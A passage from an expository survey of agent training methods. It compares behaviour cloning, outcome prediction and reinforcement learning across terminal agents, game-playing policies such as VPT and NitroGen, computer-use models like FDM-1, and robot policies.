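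Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), a separate group, obtained a worse result for ECHO in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 50,000 terminal sessions by DeepSeek-V3.2, which brought it to 9.2% on Terminal-Bench. From there, GRPO raised pass@1 to 12.3%, but ECHO raised it only to 9.6%. They made sixteen attempts at each task, and the standard errors are about half a point, so noise from too few attempts is unlikely to explain the gap. ECHO did better when only one of the sixteen attempts had to succeed, with a pass@16 of 25.8% against 23.6% for GRPO.

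Their RL stage lasted 135 steps instead of 500, and they used different demonstrations and tasks, so this does not exactly repeat the original experiment. The result is still a reason not to expect a doubling in practice, because most developers of language agents start from demonstrations. With the 4-billion-parameter version of the model, ECHO and GRPO scored nearly the same, at 5.9% and 5.6%.

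### Adding prediction to the demonstrations themselves

The main proposal in *Don't Mask the Environment* is a change to the cloning stage. Ordinary cloning leaves the terminal output out of the loss, and the proposed method, ActObs, includes it:

$$L = -\frac{\sum_{i \in A} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i \in O} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{|A| + \lambda |O|}$$

The set $A$ contains the tokens the demonstrator wrote, $O$ contains those the terminal returned, and $y_i$ is a token in the session. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary behaviour cloning. With $\lambda = 1$, the default for ActObs, both kinds of token count equally. Terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens, so predicting it too nearly doubles the number of training targets without new data. Unlike early experience, ActObs covers only the results of the demonstrator's own commands.

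All the models then went through the same GRPO training, with no prediction loss. The table shows their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in percent, before and after that stage:

| Model and measure | Cloning: before RL | After RL | ActObs: before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
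| Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | 24.7 | 23.6 | 22.5 | 27.0 |

Before RL, predicting the output brought no clear benefit and seems to have made the 8B model slightly worse. After RL, the 4B ActObs model beat the cloned model on both measures. The 8B ActObs model was less reliable than its cloned counterpart on a single attempt, but it solved 24 different tasks across sixteen attempts, compared with 21 for the cloned model. On code-editing tasks that neither training stage had covered, the 4B ActObs model started slightly behind the cloned model but finished ahead, at 13.9% to 9.7%.

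Zhang, Makhija and colleagues attribute the delay to how varied each policy's commands are. GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures on the same task. Two policies can have the same success rate before RL even if one repeats the same attempt and the other tries several. Cloning on actions alone pushes the network towards the demonstrator's exact command. ActObs leaves more probability on alternatives, mostly in the later parts of a command, where the options and file paths go. One task required starting a virtual machine that needed more memory than the default. The successful ActObs agent tried 128, 512 and then 1,024 megabytes, a sequence that the less varied policies never produced.

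They also examined the direction in which each loss moved the weights. At the start of cloning, the update that improved the prediction of commands also largely improved the prediction of terminal output (the cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.83). Within 10 to 20 of the 781 training steps, the two directions had become unrelated. From then on, training on commands alone did not improve the prediction of output, and the cloned model ended up predicting it worse than the original model had, a decline that ActObs prevented.

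The link between these measurements and the better results after RL is less certain. Raising the randomness of the cloned model's choices to match that of ActObs still left its pass@16 below that of ActObs. ECHO's policies were even more random, but they solved fewer tasks than ActObs followed by GRPO. So variety alone is not enough, and it must matter which alternatives the policy considers.

Several controls narrow down the explanation. A second round of cloning on commands alone left the scores before RL almost unchanged. Training on the output first and the commands afterwards used the same amount of output but reached a pass@16 of only 23.6% after RL. When the output was included in the loss only for the first 100 steps of cloning, pass@8 after RL was 19.1%, compared with 23.6% for the full method. A model trained only on output, with no commands in the loss, solved nothing, although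 the untrained model had scored 2.7%.

Two other controls altered the output. One paired each command with output from a different session. This left the policy about as varied as ActObs did but cut pass@1 from 7.9% to 3.7%, so training on false consequences clearly does harm. The other replaced the output with unrelated computer logs. That model scored 7.9%, the same as with the real output, but it didn't gain the extra variety that ActObs produced, so predicting realistic text is not enough by itself to keep a policy varied. ActObs shows its advantage only after RL, and neither control was trained with RL, so they can't show how much of that advantage depends on the real output.

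### Can prediction take the place of reward?

Giving too much weight to predicting results can make the agent worse. Shrivastava and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$, which sets this weight, from 0.001 to 0.2 and found that only those between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well. At 0.1 the agent stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2 some runs collapsed, and the agents produced useless rollouts in which the terminal's output was easy to predict.

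An agent can lower its prediction loss either by predicting better or by doing things with predictable results. A command that always prints the same line is very easy to predict and may do nothing for the task. If $\ell$ is the prediction loss on a rollout, the full gradient of its average has a term for each of these routes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ell] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

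Reducing the loss through the second term would make commands with surprising results less likely, which amounts to RL with predictability as the reward. ECHO omits this term because it treats the rollout as fixed text, so it doesn't directly reward the agent for choosing commands with predictable results. The collapse probably happens indirectly. Large prediction updates disturb the weights that also choose commands, and the policy may begin to repeat itself. Because it trains only on its own rollouts, its training data then fills up with output it can already predict. If every rollout in a group fails, GRPO has no reward signal to correct the policy.

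The researchers also trained their best 8B ECHO model for up to 100 more steps on the prediction loss alone, with no reward. The agent still attempted tasks during this training, but no test checked whether it had succeeded. Its success rate on a set of Python scripting tasks rose by 10 percentage points from about 11%. It rose by 5.2 points on another set of terminal tasks and by 3.8 on the original held-out set, but fell by 3.9 on OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set of more varied shell tasks.

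They suspect that the scripting tasks suited the method because a script's output often shows what to correct next, as when an error message identifies the faulty line. In the shell tasks where performance got worse, much of the relevant information was in files and settings that the terminal didn't display.

This result suggests that prediction alone can improve an agent that is already competent, at least on tasks where the results of an action are easy to see. It doesn't show that an agent can be trained without reward, because the model had already been through 500 steps of RL. For the three harder sets, the researchers had to discard every rollout that contained an invalid command, because otherwise the agent learned mostly to predict its own errors. They also reported the best change seen during the extra training, which tends to make such gains look larger than they are.

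### Larger models

The terminal experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the best succeeded in only about one in eight attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the standard time limit. Learning to predict a terminal's responses may help less with stronger agents that already know how a terminal responds. ECHO's results don't show the benefit shrinking at 14 billion parameters, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

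Zhang and colleagues tested the largest models. On the 165 website tasks of WebArena-Lite, Llama-3.3-70B scored 13.3% with cloning alone and 16.4% when it first learned to predict outcomes. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 12.7% and 17.6%. These are gains of about five and eight tasks. The researchers trained only small adapters in these runs to save computing power. The gain persisted at 70 billion parameters, but the test is too small to show whether it grows or shrinks with model size, and these models are still much weaker than the leading agents of 2026.

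### Must a general agent contain a world model?

For agents far more capable than these, *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that achieving a wide enough range of goals requires having learned an accurate model of the environment, whether or not developers trained the agent to predict anything.

The theorem assumes that the environment is a fully observed Markov process, meaning that the agent can see the whole state and that the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the action taken. The agent is a policy that receives a goal as part of its input. It must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far its performance may fall short of the best possible, for a large and varied set of goals, including ones that take several steps. Under these conditions, someone who knows only the policy and the goals can work out the approximate probability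 of each result of each action.

The method is to give the agent carefully chosen goals and watch what it does. As a simplified example, suppose a command works 70% of the time and the agent will use it a hundred times. The agent can aim for the command to work at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent will choose "more than" if $k$ is 60 and "at most" if $k$ is 80. It switches when $k$ is close to 70, so an observer who varies $k$ can estimate the probability from the agent's choices without asking for a prediction. Ten uses of the command would give a much rougher estimate than a hundred, which is why the result concerns agents that can pursue long goals.

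It is unrealistic to assume full observation for most computer work, where a terminal shows only a small part of the machine's state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes. It also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents, because the proof needs only goals with two alternatives, like those in the example.

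The theorem describes what a general agent must contain, but not how to train it. An agent that met the theorem's conditions would have to contain a world model whether it was trained purely by reward or by copying people. Silver and Sutton could accept this result as readily as LeCun. It counts against the idea that an agent could become general without knowing what its actions do, but it gives no reason to think that a prediction loss is the most efficient way to acquire that knowledge.

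The theorem is also consistent with the finding that GRPO improved terminal agents without improving their predictions of terminal output. Those agents failed at most of the harder tasks, so they were far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Even a policy that met them might be unable to put the information behind its choices into text. The theorem concerns information that an observer can recover from the agent's choices, while the terminal experiments measured how well a model predicts the exact text on the screen.

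## How far does copying human actions scale in games and on computers?

Behaviour cloning needs recordings that include the demonstrator's actions, and such recordings are scarce. People have uploaded millions of hours of themselves playing games and using software, but nearly all of it is video that doesn't show which keys they pressed. Paying people to record their inputs is too expensive to produce a dataset on the scale of the text used to train language models. Since 2022, several groups have inferred the actions from the video, which has let them test how well cloning works when recordings are plentiful.

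### Working out the actions from video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) developed the method in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* using Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. They paid contractors to play while software logged every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. They then used this model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web with actions, and trained a policy on the result by ordinary cloning.

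The labeller and the policy predict the same action $a_t$, but from different evidence. For a video with frames $o_1$ to $o_T$:

$$\text{labeller: } p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \qquad\qquad \text{policy: } \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The labeller can use what happened after an action to infer what the action was. If a block breaks, the player was almost certainly holding down the attack button. The policy has to predict what the player will do next, which depends on intentions that the screen may not show.

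Labelling is therefore much easier to learn. On recordings kept out of training, the labeller got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It was about a hundred times as data-efficient as a policy cloned from the same recordings. Baker and colleagues found that a labeller trained on 100 hours of recordings produced policies about as good as one trained on the full set, which would cut the cost of the human data to about $2,000.

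In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) measured how much the later frames matter by training labellers that could use different amounts of video after each action and testing them on six games. With no later video, predicted horizontal mouse movements had a correlation of only 0.11 with the real ones, and 39% of key presses were right. With a tenth of a second of later video, the correlation rose to 0.80 and the key-press accuracy to 73%. A labeller with no later video is trained with exactly the same loss as a cloned policy, so the first two figures also show how poorly cloning predicts individual actions. That doesn't necessarily make a cloned policy bad at the game, because a player often has several reasonable choices.

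### What cloning and reward each added in Minecraft

The main VPT policy had half a billion parameters and was trained on the 70,000 hours of video for thirty passes. It used a mouse and keyboard as people do, at 20 actions per second. From cloning alone, it learned to chop down trees and turn the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. It also swam, hunted animals and searched villages for supplies.

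The policy did these things much less often than people do. The contractors made 5.44 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the policy made 0.19 and never made tools. Some of this gap reflects the tasks it imitated more than its ability, because it couldn't take a goal as input and so imitated the whole range of play in the videos, including play by people pursuing other goals. When Baker and colleagues trained it further to imitate recordings of contractors building a simple house, it crafted 59 times as many items and began to make wooden and stone tools.

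They then used RL to train for a specific goal, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game. This usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The reward wasn't sparse, since the agent earned something for each item on the way to the pickaxe. Even so, the starting policy made an enormous difference:

| Training | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| RL from random weights | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
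| Cloning on web video | Crafting tables, at 0.19 per hour |
| Cloning on web video, then on house-building | Stone tools |
| Cloning on web video, then RL | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Cloning on web video, then on early-game video, then RL | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |

RL from scratch failed at the first step, collecting a log. An agent already facing a tree must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive actions to get one. A policy that presses the button at random half the time would do this on average once in $2^{60}$ (about a billion billion) attempts.

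After both rounds of cloning, RL produced an agent that made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. Contractors with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of games and found diamonds in 15%, though they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12%. RL took the agent well past anything it had done after cloning alone, but the agent had already learned something about the later steps from the videos, which included players smelting iron in furnaces.

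To preserve that knowledge during RL, Baker and colleagues had to penalize the agent for moving away from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, the agent forgot skills before they could earn a reward. Its progress stopped after about 100,000 games, and it made nothing more advanced than a crafting table.

The RL stage used about 14 billion frames, or some 194,000 hours of the agent's own play, nearly three times the length of the video collection. In this experiment, cloning was necessary for success, and RL was far more than a minor refinement. The comparison somewhat exaggerates RL's contribution, since only the RL-trained agents had a specific goal, and the researchers had designed the reward by hand for that goal.

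### From one game to a thousand

VPT's labeller worked only for Minecraft. Choi and colleagues wanted one that would work across games, so they had 14 people spend a month recording 335 hours of activity in 31 games and applications. On most measures of accuracy, their labeller beat labellers trained separately for each of six games. It was much less reliable on games missing from its training data, getting 48% of key presses right in the shooter *Battlefield 6* and 28% in *Ogu and the Secret Forest*. In *Battlefield 6* it also misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of three, but a short sample of correctly labelled play from the game fixed this.

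Choi and colleagues used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay. They tested the resulting policy only on robot tasks, so their experiments do not show how well it would play a game. Adding the machine-labelled video to 259 hours of human recordings raised success at navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%, but reduced success at handling objects from 96.6% to 92.2%. They suggest that handling objects depends more on precise labels than on the quantity and variety of data.

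*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of the guesswork by using videos in which players display a picture of their controller, with each button lighting up as they press it. The team trained a network to read these pictures, and it identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. As *Cortex* (2026) points out, NitroGen's labels are therefore not the output of an inverse dynamics model. The team hid the controller from the policy during training so that it couldn't read the button presses off the screen.

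The researchers started with 71,000 hours of gameplay video. A policy trained on all of it too often took no action, so they kept only stretches where the player was active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, although only 91 had over 100 hours each.

Without further training, the cloned policy could complete some tasks in many games, including ones that generate a new level each time. Magne and colleagues tested ten games, with three tasks per game and five attempts at each task, so each game's score is only a rough estimate.

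To test learning on a new game, the researchers pretrained a policy with that game left out of the data, then trained it to imitate a limited number of recordings from the game. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch on those recordings with the same amount of computation. They ran this test on two games, and pretraining improved the success rate by an average of 10% in one and 25% in the other.

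The headline gain of 52% comes from combat tasks in the second game, with 30 hours of recordings. Navigation in that game improved by 25%, and tasks that depended on rules specific to the game improved by only 5%. These gains are relative, so a rise from 30% to about 46% would count as a 52% gain. They show that experience of many games makes the next one easier to learn from demonstrations, at least where it has something in common with the others, but not that the agent can play a new game without demonstrations.

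NitroGen acts on a single frame at a time and can't follow instructions or plan far ahead. Magne and colleagues present it as a starting point and suggest RL as one way to improve its planning and success rate.

The total hours of play in these projects are a poor guide to how much data an agent needs, because an agent can start from a pretrained model. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trained its main policy by cloning only 150 hours of synthetic demonstrations in Minecraft and Roblox, with no RL. But the policy started from Qwen3.5-4B, which had already learned from a large amount of other data. NitroGen had no language component, and OpenAI trained VPT without any language modelling.

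### Copying how people use computers

The largest collection of recordings is for ordinary computer use. In February 2026, Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, introduced a model called FDM-1 in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*. The company followed VPT's method: it trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings by contractors, used it to label an 11-million-hour collection of video, and trained FDM-1 on a portion of that collection. The full collection is more than 150 times as long as VPT's.

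FDM-1 is trained mainly by behaviour cloning, because it learns to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the earlier frames and actions. It is not a world model, although FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which usually means one, and although the network that compresses its video input learns by filling in hidden parts of recordings.

Screen recordings suit this kind of labelling because the screen often shows what the user did. If a "K" appears in a document, the user probably pressed the K key. Other actions become visible only later. Copying text, for example, changes nothing on the screen until the user pastes it. The labeller therefore starts with the actions it can identify most confidently and uses them to help infer the rest.

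The policy also needs a long memory, because a design or spreadsheet task can depend on something the user did an hour earlier. VPT could use only about six seconds of video. Standard Intelligence's compression fits about an hour and 40 minutes of 30-frame-per-second video into a million tokens.

To test whether machine labels were good enough, the company compared policies trained on them with policies trained on contractors' recordings, running 5,000 rollouts per task at each stage of training. The policies trained on machine-labelled video did better at hitting targets with the mouse, operating menus and buttons, and remembering symbols, but they improved more slowly at typing and remembering words. The company attributes the slower progress to errors in the labels. Such errors can matter more in typing, because one wrong letter can spoil a command, while a slightly wrong mouse movement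 often does no harm.

The company ran these tests itself, and it reports no result on a public benchmark that would allow a comparison with other computer-use agents. In its demonstrations, FDM-1 also shapes a gear in design software, finds a bug in a mock banking app and steers a real car with arrow keys after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data. These show that the model can do varied tasks, but not how often it succeeds. The company reports 50% accuracy for driving at the start of fine-tuning, but this measures how often the model predicted whether the driver pressed left, right or no key, not how well it drove.

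Standard Intelligence had six employees when it raised $75 million in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026). In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company called the FDM-1 results "early" and said the money would pay for several orders of magnitude more computation. FDM-1 is good evidence that developers can now label recordings of computer use on a huge scale, but it is still unclear whether cloning on that scale produces a reliable computer-use agent.

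### Better prediction or better play?

Several groups have looked for *scaling laws* in behaviour cloning, like those that relate a language model's prediction loss to its data and computation. Most of their results concern how well the policy predicts recorded actions, and only some concern how well it performs when it acts:

| Work | Whose actions the policy copied | What the researchers measured | Result |
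|---|---|---|---|
| Tuyls and colleagues | A scripted bot playing NetHack | Prediction loss | Best network size grows as $C^{0.61}$ and best dataset size as $C^{0.39}$ |
| Tuyls and colleagues | The same bot | Game score | Best network size grows as $C^{0.51}$ and best dataset size as $C^{0.49}$ |
| *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* | People playing *Bleeding Edge* | Prediction loss | The best balance of network and data depends on the design of the network |
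| Yue and colleagues | People playing many 3D games | Prediction loss | Loss above a fixed minimum falls as $D^{-0.2336}$ |

Here $C$ is the amount of computation used in training and $D$ is the number of recorded frames.

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, provide the best evidence about performance because they measured both loss and score for the same policies. They trained these policies to imitate trained agents in eight Atari games and a bot called AutoAscend in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Their exponents imply that, with ten times as much computation, the lowest loss comes from a network about four times as large and about two and a half times as much data, while the highest score comes from increasing both about threefold. This difference may not be real, since the error ranges overlap and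 a second fitting method gave almost the same exponents for loss and score.

Within each game, lower loss went with a higher score. Tuyls and colleagues described the best score for a given amount of computation with the formula

$$R(C) = \frac{1}{a\,C^{\gamma} + b}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the results. Because $\gamma$ is negative, the first term in the denominator shrinks as computation grows, and the score approaches a ceiling of $1/b$. In Atari, the ceiling matched the score of the agent that the policy was copying. In NetHack, the formula predicts that the score will level off well below AutoAscend's.

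They trained larger NetHack policies to test their forecasts. The loss matched the forecast almost exactly, and the scores were slightly better than forecast. Their best policy scored 7,784, up from 4,504 for the best earlier method that used only recordings. RL methods that learned only from recorded games scored at most 201. However, the bot that the policies copied averaged 17,274 in the demonstrations, more than twice the best policy's score. Another group's agent reached 10,588 by combining cloning with RL in the live game.

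Part of the shortfall may come from information that the bot used and the policy lacked. AutoAscend tracks events from much earlier in the game and checks what the player is carrying. Prediction loss fell considerably when the researchers gave the policy a longer history, up to 4,096 steps, and also fell when they added the list of carried items. Even a perfect copy of AutoAscend would not be a strong player by human standards, since people score about 127,000 on average.

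These demonstrators were all programs, which can produce unlimited data and behave consistently. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) instead covers recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, the combat game that Jelley and colleagues also used. It reports smooth scaling both for behaviour cloning and for predicting the next observation. The best way to use extra computation for cloning depended on how the network processed images. Networks that first converted each image into tokens needed the dataset to grow much faster than the network, while those that used a convolutional network (a standard design for image processing) needed the opposite. No single scaling exponent therefore applies to all cloning. The work measured only loss, so it is unclear how much better the agents would have played.

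The VPT results give a reason not to assume that they would have. Baker and colleagues found that loss did not consistently track performance in Minecraft. After seven passes through the web videos, the policy began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions, but its play didn't get worse. Its play stopped improving a third of the way through training, although its loss on held-out web video kept falling. But later versions did better than earlier ones after further cloning on house-building, so the extra training had taught the policy something that didn't show in its ordinary play.

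Some abilities also appeared abruptly as the amount of data grew. In a separate comparison, policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video. After further cloning, only the policy trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. That policy was also about seven times as large as the others, so its size may be part of the explanation.

### Does scale teach a policy to look at the screen?

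Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, studied loss and behaviour together in an open model called Pixels2Play. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D games with a mouse and keyboard, and trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the largest, this formula fitted the loss on held-out recordings:

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

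The loss here is the *perplexity* of the key presses, which would be 1 if the policy predicted every one with certainty. Doubling the data reduces the part of the loss above 1.111 by about 15%. With the 500 million frames used for this experiment, about 7,000 hours of play, the formula gives a loss of about 1.13. Halving the part above 1.111 would then take about 19 times as much play, or roughly 135,000 hours.

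The loss is so close to its minimum partly because most key presses are easy to predict. People hold a key down for many frames in a row, and Pixels2Play receives earlier actions as input. The few frames in which a player makes an important decision have little effect on the average loss, even if they determine whether the player succeeds.

In one maze in the shooter *Quake*, the player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. Without instructions, Pixels2Play consistently failed to press all three. Yue and colleagues attribute this to how little the actions of a player who skips a button differ from those of one who presses it. A policy can predict nearly every action in the maze correctly and still never get out. Pixels2Play succeeded much more often when given the instruction "press the red button", so it had learned from cloning how to press the buttons but needed the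 instruction to do so reliably.

They also found that a policy could do well on recordings and badly in the live game because the recordings were compressed and the live images weren't. This small difference changed the policy's actions. Varying the colours, sharpness and position of the training images reduced the problem.

Larger policies did not always play better. The researchers built two simple test games, one in which the agent drives a hovercraft around a track and one in which it shoots at an enemy:

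| Parameters | Seconds per lap (lower is better) | Hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 44 | 28 |
| 1.2 billion | 37 | 37 |

The largest policy was best at shooting, but it only equalled the 300-million-parameter policy on the track. Each figure is an average of just three runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Larger networks also take longer to choose an action, which can offset some of their advantage in a real-time game. In commercial games, the researchers judged the play themselves, without knowing which policy they were watching, and preferred the largest policy.

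The title's claim about causal reasoning concerns a well-known weakness of cloning, in which a policy learns to rely on a clue that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. In Pixels2Play, this clue is the player's previous action. A policy can predict most key presses by repeating the last one, without using the image.

To test how much the policy relies on the screen, Yue and colleagues replaced some frames with frames from another scene in the same game, left the record of earlier actions unchanged, and measured how much the policy's predictions changed. A larger change means more reliance on the screen. The change generally grew with both network size and the amount of data, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. This is encouraging for cloning because it suggests that scale can reduce reliance on earlier actions without any reward.

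The measure is weaker evidence of causal reasoning in a broader sense. A policy could react strongly to the image and still choose the wrong action, or rely on a misleading detail in it. The measure also kept rising after policies began to overfit, when their predictions on new recordings were getting worse.

These projects are hard to compare because each group tests its policies on different games. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) addresses this with a shared benchmark that scores models on recordings from 21 big-budget games and in live play. Running both kinds of test on the same models would show more directly when better prediction of human actions leads to better play.

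## What do robots show about copying, video prediction and reward?

Robots are a demanding test of the claim, because both copying and trial and error are expensive for them. Developers of language models started with published text, and developers of game agents started with uploaded video, but there is no comparable store of robot actions. Developers usually create one through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot's arms through a task while software records every movement. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots*, this is slow and costly, and it often produces recordings of the same tasks in the same places.

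Learning from reward is slow too. The RL stage that taught OpenAI's Minecraft agent to make a diamond pickaxe took about 194,000 hours of play, which could be spread over many copies of the game. A single robot working day and night would need about 22 years to get as much practice, and someone would have to put the objects back after each attempt.

### Cloning at scale

Several groups have now collected enough recordings to measure how much robots gain from more copying. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) describes policies trained on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling. Xiaomi's technical report *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a policy trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. A person does the task with the gripper while cameras record it, so no robot is needed. Allshire, Singh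 and colleagues released 3,553 hours of teleoperation covering 195 tasks, along with their code and recordings of their tests, in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026).

All three projects use behaviour cloning. The policy receives camera images and usually an instruction, and learns to predict the next short sequence of movements in the recording. The projects measured success in different ways:

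| Work | Recordings used | Measure | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist AI | Up to 270,000 hours | Error in predicting the next action; success on robots | Not given | Error falls as a power of the amount of data; success reaches 99% in some cases |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, familiar tasks in new places | None to about 20,000 hours | Success on four tasks | Not given with the result | Rises from 26% to 75% |
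| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, new tasks | Over 100,000 hours, then 36 hours on the new tasks | Success on four tasks | 10 per task | 75% |
| Allshire and colleagues | 7,000 hours, including unreleased data | Complete success on three tasks | 50 per task | 33% for the best designs |

Xiaomi's first test shows most clearly how well a cloned policy works in unfamiliar surroundings. The robots had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa. Every policy's final training on robot data included these tasks, but not the rooms or the particular objects. The policy trained without gripper recordings succeeded 26% of the time, and one trained on about 2,500 hours of them succeeded 53% of the time. Doubling the recordings three times, to about 20,000 hours, raised the success rate by another 22 percentage points, with the last doubling adding six.

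Xiaomi limited this comparison to 20,000 hours to save computation, so the rise to 75% came from a fifth of the full 100,000 hours. If every further doubling added six points, reaching 95% would take about 200,000 hours. It could take far more, because the remaining failures may be the hardest to remove.

The Decoder's headline that more data beats bigger models is true of Xiaomi's measurements of prediction error, but the difference is smaller on real robots. The last doubling of the data raised success by six points, while doubling the model from 5 to 10 billion parameters raised it by four.

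In the test on new tasks, Xiaomi's policy succeeded in 30 of 40 trials after fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of recordings per task. The comparison policy, $\pi_{0.5}$ from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 16. (The $\pi$ is part of the product's name, not the symbol for a policy.) On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that tests precision, memory and long tasks, Xiaomi's policy set a record with a success rate of just 14%.

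Generalist AI relied mainly on prediction error. It fitted the error on each set of tasks, after fine-tuning, with the formula

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Unlike the formula fitted to the game policy Pixels2Play, this one has no minimum, so it predicts that the error will approach zero as the data grow. That can't hold indefinitely, because people don't always make the same movement in the same situation. The company also found that a model with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

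Allshire and colleagues compared many versions of their policies and found that those with lower prediction error, meaning their movements were closer to held-out recordings, succeeded more often on real arms. The ordinary validation loss, which measures a single step in the process of generating a movement, did not reliably track success, and in one run it rose while the robot was still improving. Generalist AI's choice of measure therefore seems reasonable, though Allshire and colleagues warn that this measure can't predict how often a policy will succeed at a given task.

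Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots, in which more pretraining led to more successes. But the highest success rates required both the full pretraining and over 550 hours of recordings of the task itself. Policies with only 5.6 hours of task recordings did worse. Cloning can evidently make a robot reliable at a task when the developer has a great many demonstrations of it, but that is a weaker result than reliability across tasks.

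Allshire and colleagues document their results more openly, and those results are more sobering. One of their two best designs put all the bottles into a bin in 73.5% of trials, loaded both plates correctly into a dish rack in 23.2%, and turned all the mugs the right way up in 2%. It earned about two-thirds of the available partial credit, so it usually got some way into a task before failing. The pretrained policy never succeeded at folding a cardboard box, and ten more hours of consistent demonstrations raised its score only to 24%. It seemed to have learned what the task involved but couldn't make the small corrections needed to finish, so the researchers collected recordings of people taking over when it got into difficulty.

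The robot policies also relied too much on earlier actions, as in the game experiments. They received their own recent movements as input to keep their motion smooth. A policy finished folding a T-shirt in 5 of 10 trials when given four past movements, and in 8 of 10 when given only one. In one example from another task, the arm failed to pick up a bottle but continued to the bin as if it were holding one.

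### Predicting video together with actions

Some developers now train *world-action models*, which predict the next images as well as the next movements. In principle, this joint prediction separates into the two kinds of learning that matter here. If $g$ is the instruction, $h_t$ everything the robot has observed so far, $a_t$ its action and $o_t$ what its cameras show afterwards, then

$$\log p(a_t, o_t \mid h_t, g) = \underbrace{\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log p(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)}_{\text{predicting the result}}$$

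A model that predicts only video from an instruction mixes the two:

$$p(o_t \mid h_t, g) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h_t, g)\, p(o_t \mid h_t, a)$$

A video model predicting the next image has to anticipate both what the demonstrator would do and how the world would respond. A model that generates a convincing video of a robot picking up a cup has therefore learned to copy a choice, even if its training data contained no record of the robot's movements. Its success is evidence for imitation as well as outcome prediction.

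*VERA*, the system in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), separates video prediction from action prediction. A video model with 14 billion parameters generates a short clip of the robot following the instruction. An inverse dynamics model, the kind of network other groups used to label game video with actions, then infers which movements would produce the clip. The robot carries out the first part of those movements, and the video model generates a new clip from the current camera images.

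The translation from video to movement relies on a learned matrix $J(p)$ for each pixel $p$, which describes how that pixel would shift if each joint moved slightly. If $v(p)$ is the shift seen in the generated clip, the system chooses the movement $\delta a$ that best reproduces it:

$$\widehat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_p \lVert J(p)\,\delta a - v(p) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \delta a \rVert^2$$

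The last term discourages unnecessarily large movements. $J$ is trained partly to predict pixel motion from the robot's actual movement. This is outcome prediction in the strict sense, and it doesn't need a skilled demonstrator, because a robot moving without a task also produces suitable data.

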